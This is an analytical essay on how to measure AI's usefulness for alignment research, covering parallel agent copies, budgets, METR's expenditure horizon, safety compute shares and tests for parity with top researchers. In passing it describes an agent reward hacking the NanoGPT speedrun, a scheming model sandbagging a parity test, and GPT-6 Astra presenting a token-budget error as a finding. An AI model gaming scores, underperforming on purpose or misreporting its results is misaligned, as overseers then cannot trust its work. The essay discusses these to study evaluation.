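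Methods for reducing sycophancy can also be scored, but when many are tested, some will score well by chance. Suppose a thousand methods work equally well, and chance moves each one's score up or down with a standard deviation of two points. The top scorer will appear about 6.5 points better than average. The team would need a fresh test to discover that this method was just lucky, and more copies would make such lucky winners more common.

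Other problems depend on a few good judgements. When a developer has to decide whether three tests for scheming rest on the same mistaken assumption, there is no score to show which answer is right. A thousand copies could each write an argument, but someone would still have to choose between them. If a researcher writes two papers a year, copies that do a thousand researcher-years of work each week would produce 2,000 papers a week, or 40 for each member of a team of 50 to read. AI could do the first round of reading, but if the readers are copies of the model that wrote the papers, they may well miss the same mistakes.

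For work that improves through repeated criticism and revision, such as choosing a research direction, running copies faster could help more than running more of them, because a fast copy can go through many rounds in a day. Neither more speed nor more copies would help much if the model can't tell good criticism from bad.

### When the count is informative

The count is most informative when AI can do many separate tasks from start to finish, such as reading transcripts for signs of misbehaviour. One transcript rarely depends on another, so λ should be close to 1, and people can reread a sample to see what the AI missed. If AI finds as many problems as 40 trained readers would, "40 readers" is a fair description of its contribution.

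Counting AI copies as human researchers can be badly misleading for research as a whole. *Efficiency vs Capability* models research as a set of tasks, some of which only humans can do. On those tasks, any number of AI copies is equivalent to zero researchers, and by Amdahl's law those tasks limit the overall speedup.

A developer can check whether its figure measures research by asking how the figure would change if the same chips ran a worse model at the same speed. Tokens per day would stay the same, and agent-workdays might even rise because the weaker agents would take longer to finish their tasks, so both measure compute. Only the quality factor would be sure to fall, provided the developer had calculated it from finished work.

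Trammell suggests measuring returns to parallel work directly, by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. An alignment team could assign one, ten and then a hundred copies to the same failure for a week each, with the same experiment compute each time. If ten copies achieved 2.5 times as much as one, λ over that range would be 0.4. If teams of five and twenty engineers also worked on the failure under the same conditions, the developer could set its threshold at matching the twenty engineers' result, however many copies that took.

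## Pricing AI research labour and its experiments

A claim that AI is useful for alignment research needs to include a budget. A hundred copies of a model that can match twenty engineers are little help to a safety team that can't afford to run them. With unlimited money, a weak model might also match the engineers, because the team could pay for thousands of attempts and for people to pick out the few good ones.

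### Three costs of one project

The costs of an AI research project are inference, experiment compute, and the time people spend directing the AI and checking its work. In a hypothetical example, a team wants to halve sycophancy in a small model.

| Cost | Researcher alone | Agent directed by a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | $0 | $3,000 |
| Experiment compute | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Human time at $150 an hour | $9,000 (60 hours) | $1,500 (10 hours) |
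| Total | $13,000 | $16,500 |

Using the agent costs about a quarter more than having the researcher do the job, but comparing only the agent's inference cost with the researcher's wages would make it seem to cost a third as much. A team that is short of people might still prefer the agent. With 60 hours of staff time, it could finish one project by hand, or six with agents if it had $99,000 to spend.

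In conceptual work, human time is likely to be the largest cost. Suppose an agent reads a safety argument and lists 40 possible flaws for $200 of inference. An expert paid $150 an hour spends an hour checking each one, for a total of $6,000, and finds that four are real. Each real flaw then costs $1,550 to find, and halving the price of inference would reduce that by only $25.

The budget also has to cover failures. An agent that spends $5,000 per project and succeeds in one of three costs $15,000 per success.

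### METR's expenditure horizon

METR has proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which puts inference and experiment compute on the same scale as human labour. It is the budget at which an agent and a human would improve a result by the same amount. Spending on the agent yields more improvement than spending on the human only below that budget. Finding the horizon requires plotting improvement against spending for both people and the agent.

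METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contributors developed the Muon optimizer in this contest, and they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes.

For the human curve, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who estimated that six of their improvements had taken 142 hours and saved 9.8% of training time in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind every record, and corrected its estimates upwards because it had underestimated the contributors' hours. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%, which METR priced at $150 an hour and rounded to $2,500. METR left out the contributors' computing costs, which were only about $3,000 to $4,000 per contributor across all their records.

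For the agent curves, METR started six models from the March 2026 record and spent up to $10,000 on each run over five days. Each agent had continuous access to 32 H100 chips, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times and found that the gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

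Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300. After spending that much, it had gained about 1.3%, roughly what a person would gain with the same money at METR's rate. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300. These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 horizon | Gain at that point | GPT-5.5 horizon | Gain at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
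| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

Raising the human cost from $2,500 to $10,000 more than quadruples both horizons but barely changes the gains, because the agents had almost stopped improving. The gain may therefore be the more reliable measure, except at the lowest human cost, where both horizons fall almost to zero and GPT-5.5 overtakes Opus 4.8.

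The horizons also include some improvements that the contest would reject. Its maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's were fit to merge. One rejected change kept training past its planned end and stopped as soon as the model reached the target. METR considers this a form of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to measure). An alignment team would face the same problem if an agent reduced sycophancy only on the questions in the team's test.

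METR lists other limits. The method compares agents working alone with humans working alone, although a human helped by an agent might beat both. It also requires a clear score and fairly steady progress, because a field that advances by rare breakthroughs gives no reliable curve. A model may also have been trained on the answers. When METR started agents from a record set in 2024, it found signs that their training had included later records, so it did not count those runs as evidence.

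Researchers could measure a horizon for reducing sycophancy by using tests the agent has never seen in place of METR's reruns. They can't draw either curve for most conceptual work because it has no score.

### Why longer runs stop paying

The idea that agents do best on small budgets goes back at least to 2024, when *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, compared agents with 61 human experts on seven machine learning tasks. When both had two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Both could split their time over several attempts, and only the best attempt counted. This helped the agents because they produced solutions more than ten times as fast as people, and a few of those solutions were excellent, though most scored close to zero.

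Those agents used o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the hours are long out of date, but the pattern was still visible in METR's 2026 runs. Even if $1,000 spent on an agent achieves more than $1,000 spent on a person, running the agent again may add little. METR explains this with an apple-picking model, in which the second run finds mostly the same easy improvements as the first. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, largely by recombining a few settings, and Opus 4.8 tried dozens of adjustments after the last one it kept.

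The better models kept improving as their spending rose into the thousands of dollars, gaining roughly the same amount each time it doubled. If each doubling added 0.3 percentage points (an invented figure), an agent that had spent $1,000 would need another $1,000 for the next 0.3 points, and one that had spent $8,000 would need another $8,000. Spending that $8,000 on people instead would buy a gain of about 3.2% at METR's rate.

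A developer should therefore stop using agents well before the expenditure horizon. In the earlier apple-picking example, agents and humans have done the same amount of work after about 5.1 units of spending, so running the agents to that point would save nothing compared with using people from the start. The best plan is to switch to humans after 1.8 units, when the agents have done work that would have cost 4.1 units by hand. METR calls the difference of 2.3 units the cost saving.

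During a project, an alignment team can plot its results against total spending and stop the agent when a researcher would achieve more with the next $1,000. The team should also record what earlier agents have tried, since METR expects agents to gain less on a problem that other agents have already worked on. If agents someday improve as steadily as people do, the curves may never cross, which would leave the horizon undefined. METR would then report the agent's cost per 1% gain directly, as it does for humans.

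### What OpenAI's researchers spend

OpenAI's figures give some idea of what developers will pay for AI labour. In late March 2026, its median researcher used $14 of inference a day, according to the investor Tunguz. By mid-August, OpenAI put the median at more than $600 and the 90th percentile at more than $7,000. OpenAI reported in November that the median had reached $2,400 in October, with the heaviest users spending up to $23,000. The fourfold rise between August and October fits the pace Emberson describes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

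If a safety team used AI at the October rate of $2,400 a day, inference alone would cost $600,000 per researcher over a year of 250 working days, or $30 million for a team of 50. The $1,000 daily limit in the sample definition at the start would have covered the median OpenAI researcher's inference in August but not in October.

Whether $600,000 is a lot to pay for the AI depends on the salary of the researcher it helps. Epoch AI estimates that AI researchers earn from about $50,000 a year, for a postdoc, to more than $30 million. If the alternative is to hire more researchers like them, the AI is worth its price only if it provides a parallel labour acceleration of at least 1 + $600,000/salary.

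| Researcher's annual pay | Gain needed to justify $600,000 of AI |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | 13x |
| $300,000 | 3x |
| $3 million | 1.2x |
| $30 million | 1.02x |

The same AI could therefore be a bargain for a company's senior alignment researchers and a waste of money for a university group. The table leaves out the cost of recruiting and managing researchers. It also assumes that more researchers are available to hire, which is probably not true of the best-paid ones.

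OpenAI values this usage at the API list prices that outside customers pay. Running the models presumably costs OpenAI less. But if the company is short of chips and customers would have bought the capacity, the list price is a reasonable measure of what it gives up.

List prices also change for reasons unrelated to research. In 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. A team using $600 of Luna a day would then have paid $120 for the same work. OpenAI also sells a fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol, which runs up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price but is no more intelligent. Higher spending could mean that researchers are buying speed, which may be sensible if they have little time, but it isn't evidence that they are getting more research done.

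The biggest omission from the inference figures is the compute used to run experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. If experiments made up 80% of the computing cost of an agent's work, roughly their share in METR's runs, $2,400 of inference would come with another $9,600 of experiment compute. Many OpenAI researchers use agents for work that needs far fewer experiments, so this estimate is probably too high for the median researcher, but it could be about right for a team that trains models all day to test fixes for sycophancy.

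### Falling prices for a fixed ability

AI that is too expensive for a safety team today may be affordable within a year. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) tracked the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* uses different measurements and finds a faster recent decline, with a given level of ability costing about a thirtieth as much in August 2026 as it had a year earlier.

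At these rates, inference that costs $600,000 would cost between $20,000 and $46,000 one year later. A developer with a fixed threshold and a fixed budget could therefore pass the threshold as prices fall, even if the best models don't improve. The developer should state which month's prices apply to its budget.

OpenAI's researchers spent more on AI as it got cheaper. CatalystNeuro expects this in general, because a lower price makes more uses worthwhile. Researchers also move to newer models, and a drop in the price of last year's capabilities doesn't help a team whose problem needs newer ones. Catching a subtle flaw in a safety argument may be one of those problems. The benchmarks can't show whether it is, because their questions have known answers or clear winners.

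Cheaper inference also doesn't reduce the other two costs. In the sycophancy example, a 13-fold fall in inference prices would cut the agent's inference cost from $3,000 to about $230, but the whole project would still cost about $13,700, slightly more than the researcher working alone. To cost much less than the researcher, the agent would have to run fewer experiments. METR thinks its own agents could have run fewer, because their constant access to chips probably encouraged wasteful testing.

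### Safety's share of the compute

A model can be good enough for alignment research while the safety team lacks the chips to use it. There is little public evidence on how companies divide their computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives one of the few figures, for 13–20 July. AI-driven research and development took about 12% in the same week, but neither number shows how much AI labour the safety staff had.

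Safety's 6% could be a great deal of money. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that served customers. If half went to research and development, safety's 6% would be worth about $300 million a quarter, or $1.2 billion a year. With 80% of this going to experiments, the rest would pay for 400 researchers at $600,000 each. This suggests that a small share can be enough to fund a small team, though the half is a guess and one week in July may not be typical.

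Anthropic warns against reading the share as a measure of effort. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company says safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. But a low share could also reflect a shortage of chips.

The share also depends on what counts as safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, describes a large amount of safety compute that goes to monitoring models rather than alignment research. A company that included it could report a large safety share even if its alignment researchers were short of compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, put monitoring for misuse in a separate category and count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Under their rule, a training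 method that made a model both less sycophantic and better at mathematics would not count towards safety.

Dean and Larsen want companies to log every job on their chips, publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check them. The logs would link each agent to the training runs it starts. They would also help a safety team price a single result, because the team could add up the inference and experiments behind it. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic considers compute one of the easiest parts of AI research to verify.

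*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take compute for safety research from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from capabilities research delays new capabilities, which gives safety work more time before each one arrives but also postpones the benefits to customers. In the baseline case, taking compute from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. Cutting capabilities research as well improves on this by at most one percentage point. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how well safety research turns compute into lower risk, which is what a usefulness threshold is supposed to establish.

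Slowing capabilities work doesn't automatically make chips available for safety research. In August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. A company that wants a pause to benefit alignment research has to reserve the chips in advance and define the reservation more clearly than OpenAI did when it promised 20% to Superalignment.

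### Writing the budget down

A budget for sycophancy experiments, again with invented figures, might allow at most $13,000 per independently replicated result, including failed attempts. This would cover inference at December 2026 list prices, experiment compute at the rate the company charges its other teams, and staff time at $150 an hour. Each project would have two weeks, and its training runs would have to start within a day of the request.

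The $13,000 is what the researcher in the example would cost without AI. A developer with money but few researchers could allow more spending and instead limit staff time to ten hours per result. For conceptual work, it could cap expert hours per real flaw found, since inference would be a small part of the cost.

If a team misses the target, the developer needs to know whether the AI wasn't capable enough or was given too little compute. The developer could rerun a few randomly chosen failed projects with as much compute as the agents can use. If the projects still fail, more chips won't help. If they succeed, the model was already capable enough, and the developer can decide whether the results are worth the extra cost.

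## Testing for parity with top human researchers

A team that sets a budget for AI also has to state how good the AI's research must be. Expert parity requires the AI's research to be at least as good as that of the best human researchers. Carlsmith's version, the "alignment MVP" (after Leike's "minimum viable product"), is an AI that safely meets that standard in all the cognitive work of alignment research.

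### Why Carlsmith chose the top of the field

Carlsmith arrives at this level by comparing two routes to a superintelligence that does what its developers intend. People could do all of the alignment research themselves (the humans-only route), or they could first build an alignment MVP and then do the rest of the research with its help.

He argues that the second route works whenever the first one does. An alignment MVP should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence without help could also build the MVP. They could then still do everything they could have done without it. The second route might also succeed where the first fails, and he expects it to be faster if both would work. He notes that people already assume something similar about capabilities, since they expect developers to automate capabilities research before anyone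 builds superintelligence.

The argument depends on AI matching top experts because the humans-only route would have used top experts. AIs that only match average researchers would not be a safe substitute, because even thousands of them may fail to solve a problem that only the two or three best people in the field can solve.

If both routes fail, developers would have to give up on superintelligence or find a way to enhance human researchers, for example by running detailed copies of human brains on computers. Carlsmith thinks AI below the MVP level would still be useful then, because it could help produce evidence that the problem is this hard.

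### How much can people still do?

One reader of the essay said it was unclear what "top-human-level" automation means if people remain part of the process. Research that requires people is not fully automated, and the pace of their work would limit how much research a developer could get from extra chips. The reader also thought that the phrase "all the cognitive tasks" conflicted with a passage in which AI does limited tasks with short-term aims. Alignment research includes making sure that all the pieces add up to a workable plan, and that task is neither limited nor short-term.

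Carlsmith replied that doubters could assume AI that is ready for hand-off and can pursue long-term plans, and that his analysis would change little. He also thinks people could supervise without slowing the research, by reading the work as the AI produces it and intervening only if they find a problem.

That works only if reviewers keep up with the AI. If they fall behind, later papers will build on earlier ones that nobody has checked. A developer could remove the ambiguity by stating what people may do during a parity test. For example, it might let them read everything but count a task as failed if the AI needed a correction to finish it.

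### Milestones below parity

Several other milestones are easier to reach than an alignment MVP, or at least say less about how good the research has to be.

| Milestone | Who AI is compared with | Work covered | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research intern | A skilled researcher, as a gauge of task length | Well-defined research tasks | Declared reached by OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Replacement of a junior researcher | An entry-level employee | The employee's whole job | None (a question in Anthropic's staff surveys) |
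| Automated coder | An AI project's coding staff | All of the project's coding | About 2030 (Greenblatt's median, spring 2026) |
| Automated AI researcher | Not stated | Deep learning and alignment research, under human supervision | March 2028 (OpenAI's goal) |
| AI R&D parity | Human AI researchers | AI research as a whole | About 2031 (Greenblatt's median, spring 2026) |
| Alignment MVP | Top human experts | Every cognitive task in alignment research | None |

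OpenAI's intern leaves most of the judgement to people. When OpenAI announced the milestone, it wrote that people still set its research priorities, decide which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It did find signs that agents were replacing some human help with fixing broken experiments, which is a very different task from deciding which experiments to run. Several teams that held office hours for this saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

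The automated researcher planned for 2028 sounds closer to an alignment MVP, but OpenAI has not said how good the system's research must be. The company could declare success with a system that plans and finishes its own projects about as well as a competent doctoral student. Such a system would be a big step beyond the intern but would still fall well short of Carlsmith's standard.

Replacing a junior researcher is in some ways a harder test than the intern test, because it covers a whole job. A junior researcher has to notice when a task makes no sense, ask the right colleague about it, and improve over several months. AI could therefore become an automated coder before it can replace a junior researcher, even though coding staff include very senior people.

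Greenblatt forecasts about a year between full automation of coding and parity in AI research. In his essay for Redwood Research, he wrote that a true 4x productivity gain at Anthropic would have shortened his median forecast for AI R&D parity from five years to about two and a half, with the gap between the two milestones still a little over a year. He evidently expects research judgement to lag slightly behind coding. Neither milestone requires AI to match the best people on conceptual alignment work, which could take longer.

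### Designing a parity test

To test for parity, a developer first has to choose people to compare the AI with. Alignment is a young field with few experts, and a researcher who designs excellent experiments may be mediocre at proving theorems about debate. Probably no human meets the alignment MVP standard for every task, so the developer has to decide whether AI must match the best specialist in each kind of work or the best all-rounder. Before anyone has seen the AI's results, the developer could ask twenty researchers to name the strongest people in each kind of work and invite the five named most often.

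An AI at parity with top human researchers should win about half of its comparisons with them. Over 20 comparisons, such an AI would usually win between 6 and 14, but a weaker one that wins 40% of the time would average 8. Telling the two apart reliably takes about 150 comparisons. If each task takes an expert two weeks, that adds up to nearly six years of work from people who have little time to spare.

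Testers can avoid much of this cost by using research people have already done. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call their version a "shadow evaluation". They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of API credits for each paper, further credits for running experiments, and access to the web. The papers were not public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

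The authors rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, and some of the directions they proposed impressed the reviewers. But the agents dismissed those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up on their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They repeatedly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and pointed out many of the faults the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

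Stronger models have come out since, so the rejections are weak evidence about what AI can do now. The method is still one of the best available for testing parity, but it needs several changes.

#### Which tasks

The test gave the agents a research question, so it didn't measure how well they could choose one. Choosing questions may be the most valuable part of a top researcher's job. To test it, a developer could give the AI everything that an alignment team knew at the start of a quarter and ask it to choose a project. To cover the rest of the job, the developer could draw tasks at random from Epoch AI's six categories of research work, with the missing alignment tasks added. Experiments that compare AI's ideas with experienced researchers' ideas would test only one part of the job.

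#### Equal time or equal money

The human authors had spent months on their questions, while the agents had six days. The human work also cost more, since three months of one researcher's time at $150 an hour comes to about $72,000. More money alone might not have helped the agents, though, because they left over half of their API credits unspent and finished hours early.

The choice can decide which side wins. In Wijk and colleagues' earlier tests, agents beat experts when both had two hours and lost when both had 32. A developer whose plan depends on getting answers before a deadline should probably give agents and experts the same number of weeks, and report the cost separately.

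If people will supervise the AI, the test should also limit their time. METR's fixed-task pilot limited each participant to eight hours of active human time to make a training script run faster. A parity test could give an ordinary engineer eight hours to supervise an AI over six weeks, and compare the result with six weeks of a top researcher's work. If the engineer made the important decisions, the developer would have to credit the engineer rather than the AI.

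#### Blind judging

The authors who graded the agents knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge both limitations in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, and they want future studies to include collaborators who disagree with them.

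Ordinary blind peer review has a different weakness, which is that chance affects its decisions. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Developers can exploit this randomness because AI-written papers are cheap to produce. If a weak paper has a one in five chance of acceptance, a developer that submits ten has an 89% chance of at least one acceptance to announce.

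It might be better to have another human team answer the same question, then let the original authors judge the team's paper and the AI's without knowing which is which. An author who dislikes every approach but her own would mark both papers down, so the difference between her marks would still be informative. An editor would first have to rewrite both papers in the same style, since experts can often recognise AI prose.

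#### Judging the work years later

Some research looks good at first and leads nowhere. The developer could keep the papers from its test and have new experts regrade them after three years. By then, researchers may have tested some of the arguments in experiments, as happened with work on deceptive models.

A verdict in late 2029 would come too late for a developer deciding in 2028 whether to rely on its AI, but the developer can get some of the same information sooner by studying older papers by human researchers. If experts' first reviews of alignment papers from 2022 poorly predict which of those papers researchers still build on, then a panel's immediate verdict on an AI's paper should also get little weight.

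### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has held AI models to the standard of its own employees, which is lower than that of top experts. It gives the models tasks that its staff do regularly and grades the results by hand. The first round had 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A model's score is the percentage of Epoch AI's requirements for an employee's work that the model's work meets. A score of 100% would mean that the organisation could safely automate the task.

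*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 17 November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

In their research, the models repeatedly reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt, and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which is a good reason not to let a model judge its own parity test. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor.

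*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example of poor judgement from the October round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. An agent that made this mistake in a test for scheming might report that a model had refused to answer when it had only run out of tokens.

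Hong and colleagues warn against reading a score such as 82% as close to parity, because the models may be meeting the easier requirements first. A model can also meet most requirements and still fail most tasks. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only about 14% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it would do so about 60% of the time. Failures probably cluster in the same pieces of work, which would make this increase less steep. Still, AI could go from failing nearly every task to passing most of them within a few model releases.

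Grading whole projects gives a stricter measure. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on an index of real freelance jobs, in which human evaluators compare AI's work with a paid professional's. Fable 5's work was at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects. Most of these jobs are in fields such as architecture and video, so we can infer little about research from this figure, but a parity test for alignment could use the same standard for judging each project.

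Epoch AI's average is also a poor way to track progress over time. Epoch AI removed a chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Removing tasks once AI can do them keeps the average down even as the models improve. A developer would do better to keep those tasks and report how many the AI has passed.

### Is parity the right threshold?

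Parity is probably too demanding as a threshold for usefulness. METR estimates that AI was already responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic by October 2026, when the best public models were still failing every task in Epoch AI's test. A developer that waited for parity before devoting its AI to safety work could miss a large part of Carlsmith's sweet spot. His argument shows that an alignment MVP would be enough help if the humans-only route could work, but not that a less capable AI would be insufficient.

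AI may also reach parity at about the same time as it becomes dangerous. Carlsmith expects any AI capable of causing a loss of human control to be capable of top-level alignment research too, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to align its own successors. If he is right, there should be at least a short period in which someone has an AI good enough to be an alignment MVP and humans have not lost control, though that period could be too short to use.

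Recent models give some reason to doubt even this order. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra still mistook the effect of a bad token budget for a discovery. Hacking alone is not enough to take control from people, and the best researchers also make mistakes. But AI might cause a catastrophe through the few skills in which it far exceeds humans while it is still a mediocre alignment researcher. As Carlsmith says, it would eventually have to align its successors, but perhaps only after causing the catastrophe.

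A scheming model could also fail the test on purpose by withholding good research that it could do, a possibility that Carlsmith discusses and that is known as sandbagging. Because of sandbagging, a parity test measures usefulness more reliably than risk. After a failed test, the developer would be right to conclude that it can't yet get top-level research from the model, but it might wrongly conclude that the model was too weak to be dangerous.

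For conceptual alignment research, even an honest result may be hard to interpret. Carlsmith doubts that ordinary crowdworkers could reliably evaluate new work in string theory, even with AI help. Top alignment researchers know their own subject far better than that, but they disagree about what good work looks like. If half of a panel thinks a line of research is essential and the other half thinks it is a dead end, one half may judge that an AI matches top experts while the other judges that it falls short. The developer could publish each group's verdicts separately, along with the scores each group gave to the human papers. If the AI's work divides the judges as much as the experts' own work does, the AI has arguably reached parity, but it may also share the experts' mistakes.

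The best argument for testing for parity is that it covers choosing problems and judging evidence, which most other measures miss. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents did all the engineering, so counting code written or engineering hours automated would have made both projects look like near-complete successes. Running more copies at a lower price would have improved those figures further. Only the authors' reviews showed that the agents had made little progress on the research questions.

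## Whether coding gains carry over to alignment research

AI has improved fastest at engineering tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR tracks this with the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it tenfold in a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

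The growth rate is more reliable than the 27-hour figure. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, as Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's horizons to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were off by as much as people's times typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

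### Which alignment tasks these resemble

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks in its older set come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Much empirical alignment research fits this description. For example, speeding up a training script is the same job whether the script trains a better chatbot or a less sycophantic one.

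Coding gains carry over only partly to other experimental work. Someone who builds a test for scheming needs working code, but also has to decide what a scheming model would do and whether it would recognise the test. A benchmark that scored only the code would not measure either decision. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, says that most projects that take people months require collaboration, unlike its self-contained tasks.

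Alignment work may also need a much higher success rate than the 50% used for the 27-hour figure. A 50% rate is useful for code that a team can test and send back. A developer that relies on AI to judge whether a model is safe to release would want a rate closer to 99%, which METR can't measure reliably. If 2% of its tasks were broken or mislabelled, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

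Agents already perform worse on ordinary company work than on benchmarks. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam found 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google on tasks that employees actually assigned. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated from benchmark scores and got horizons 33 and 41 times as long. These ratios depend on his extrapolation, but a simpler comparison also shows a large gap. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their 50% horizon was probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure.

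### Why much of the gain could carry over

Carlsmith's case for automating empirical alignment research rests partly on its similarity to work that companies already want to automate. He describes some fields as "number go up" domains, where a single measurement shows whether the work succeeded, as can be true of reducing a model's rate of sycophancy. Most empirical alignment research is closer to what he calls normal science, in which people also have to judge whether an experiment was worth running and what the result means. He thinks parts of capabilities research require this judgment too. If a company has commercial reasons to teach AI to interpret puzzling training runs, the AI should therefore also get better at interpreting alignment experiments, though he worries that this help could come too late.

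He also argues that easily tested work can help with work that is harder to test. AI that is good at experiments could test many ways of checking AI research. For example, it could measure whether AI debate helps people answer questions whose answers the experimenters already know, or study how models trained on checkable tasks behave on uncheckable ones. A developer could then use the methods that worked best to supervise AI on conceptual questions. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI that matches top alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

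He acknowledges that these experiments are hardest to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research. Few questions in philosophy or forecasting the far future have known answers. Even if debate helps people judge mathematics problems, it may not help them judge an argument about scheming.

Formal alignment research should benefit more directly, because a computer can check a proof. AI that is good at proving theorems could probably extend Li and colleagues' results on debate. But a proof checker can't help determine how real judges behave.

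### One researcher's revised estimate

An interpretability researcher describes changing their mind in *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*. They had thought that AI might make safety research two or three times faster, but that a 10x speedup would require AI capable enough to pose a very high risk of takeover. They still believed that good ideas were the main bottleneck, but they came to think that even without great ideas, AI could help much more than they had imagined, because researchers spend so much of their thinking time on getting experimental feedback.

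Their own team was working on parameter decomposition, a method for breaking a neural network's weights into simpler parts. The team trained toy models under many settings, studied the metrics and charts to work out what was going wrong, and then either tried more settings or changed the training method. They could not test everything at the start because there were more than 20 possible loss functions (formulas for what training should penalise) and many other details to vary. A very wide search took too long to run, and people struggled to make sense of the output.

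The researcher estimated that better tools could make this work 3–5x faster than it had been a year earlier, even if the models stopped improving. Many agents would each go through a few rounds of the cycle, and people would review a shortlist of results and ideas. Most of the gain would come from agents running the searches and reading the output. The researcher thought that designing good changes to the training method was still too hard for agents, but that even a flawed suggestion might help a person see the underlying problem. A 10x speedup would require agents that could complete more rounds alone and offer better ideas.

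Two months later, the researcher cut the estimate for the same project to 1.5–2x. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so training runs that used to take under an hour now took more than three. The metrics were less clear, and people spent more time thinking about which variants made sense. The researcher stood by the 3–5x figure for the earlier phase. They still thought they had originally underestimated the speedup, but by less than they had believed.

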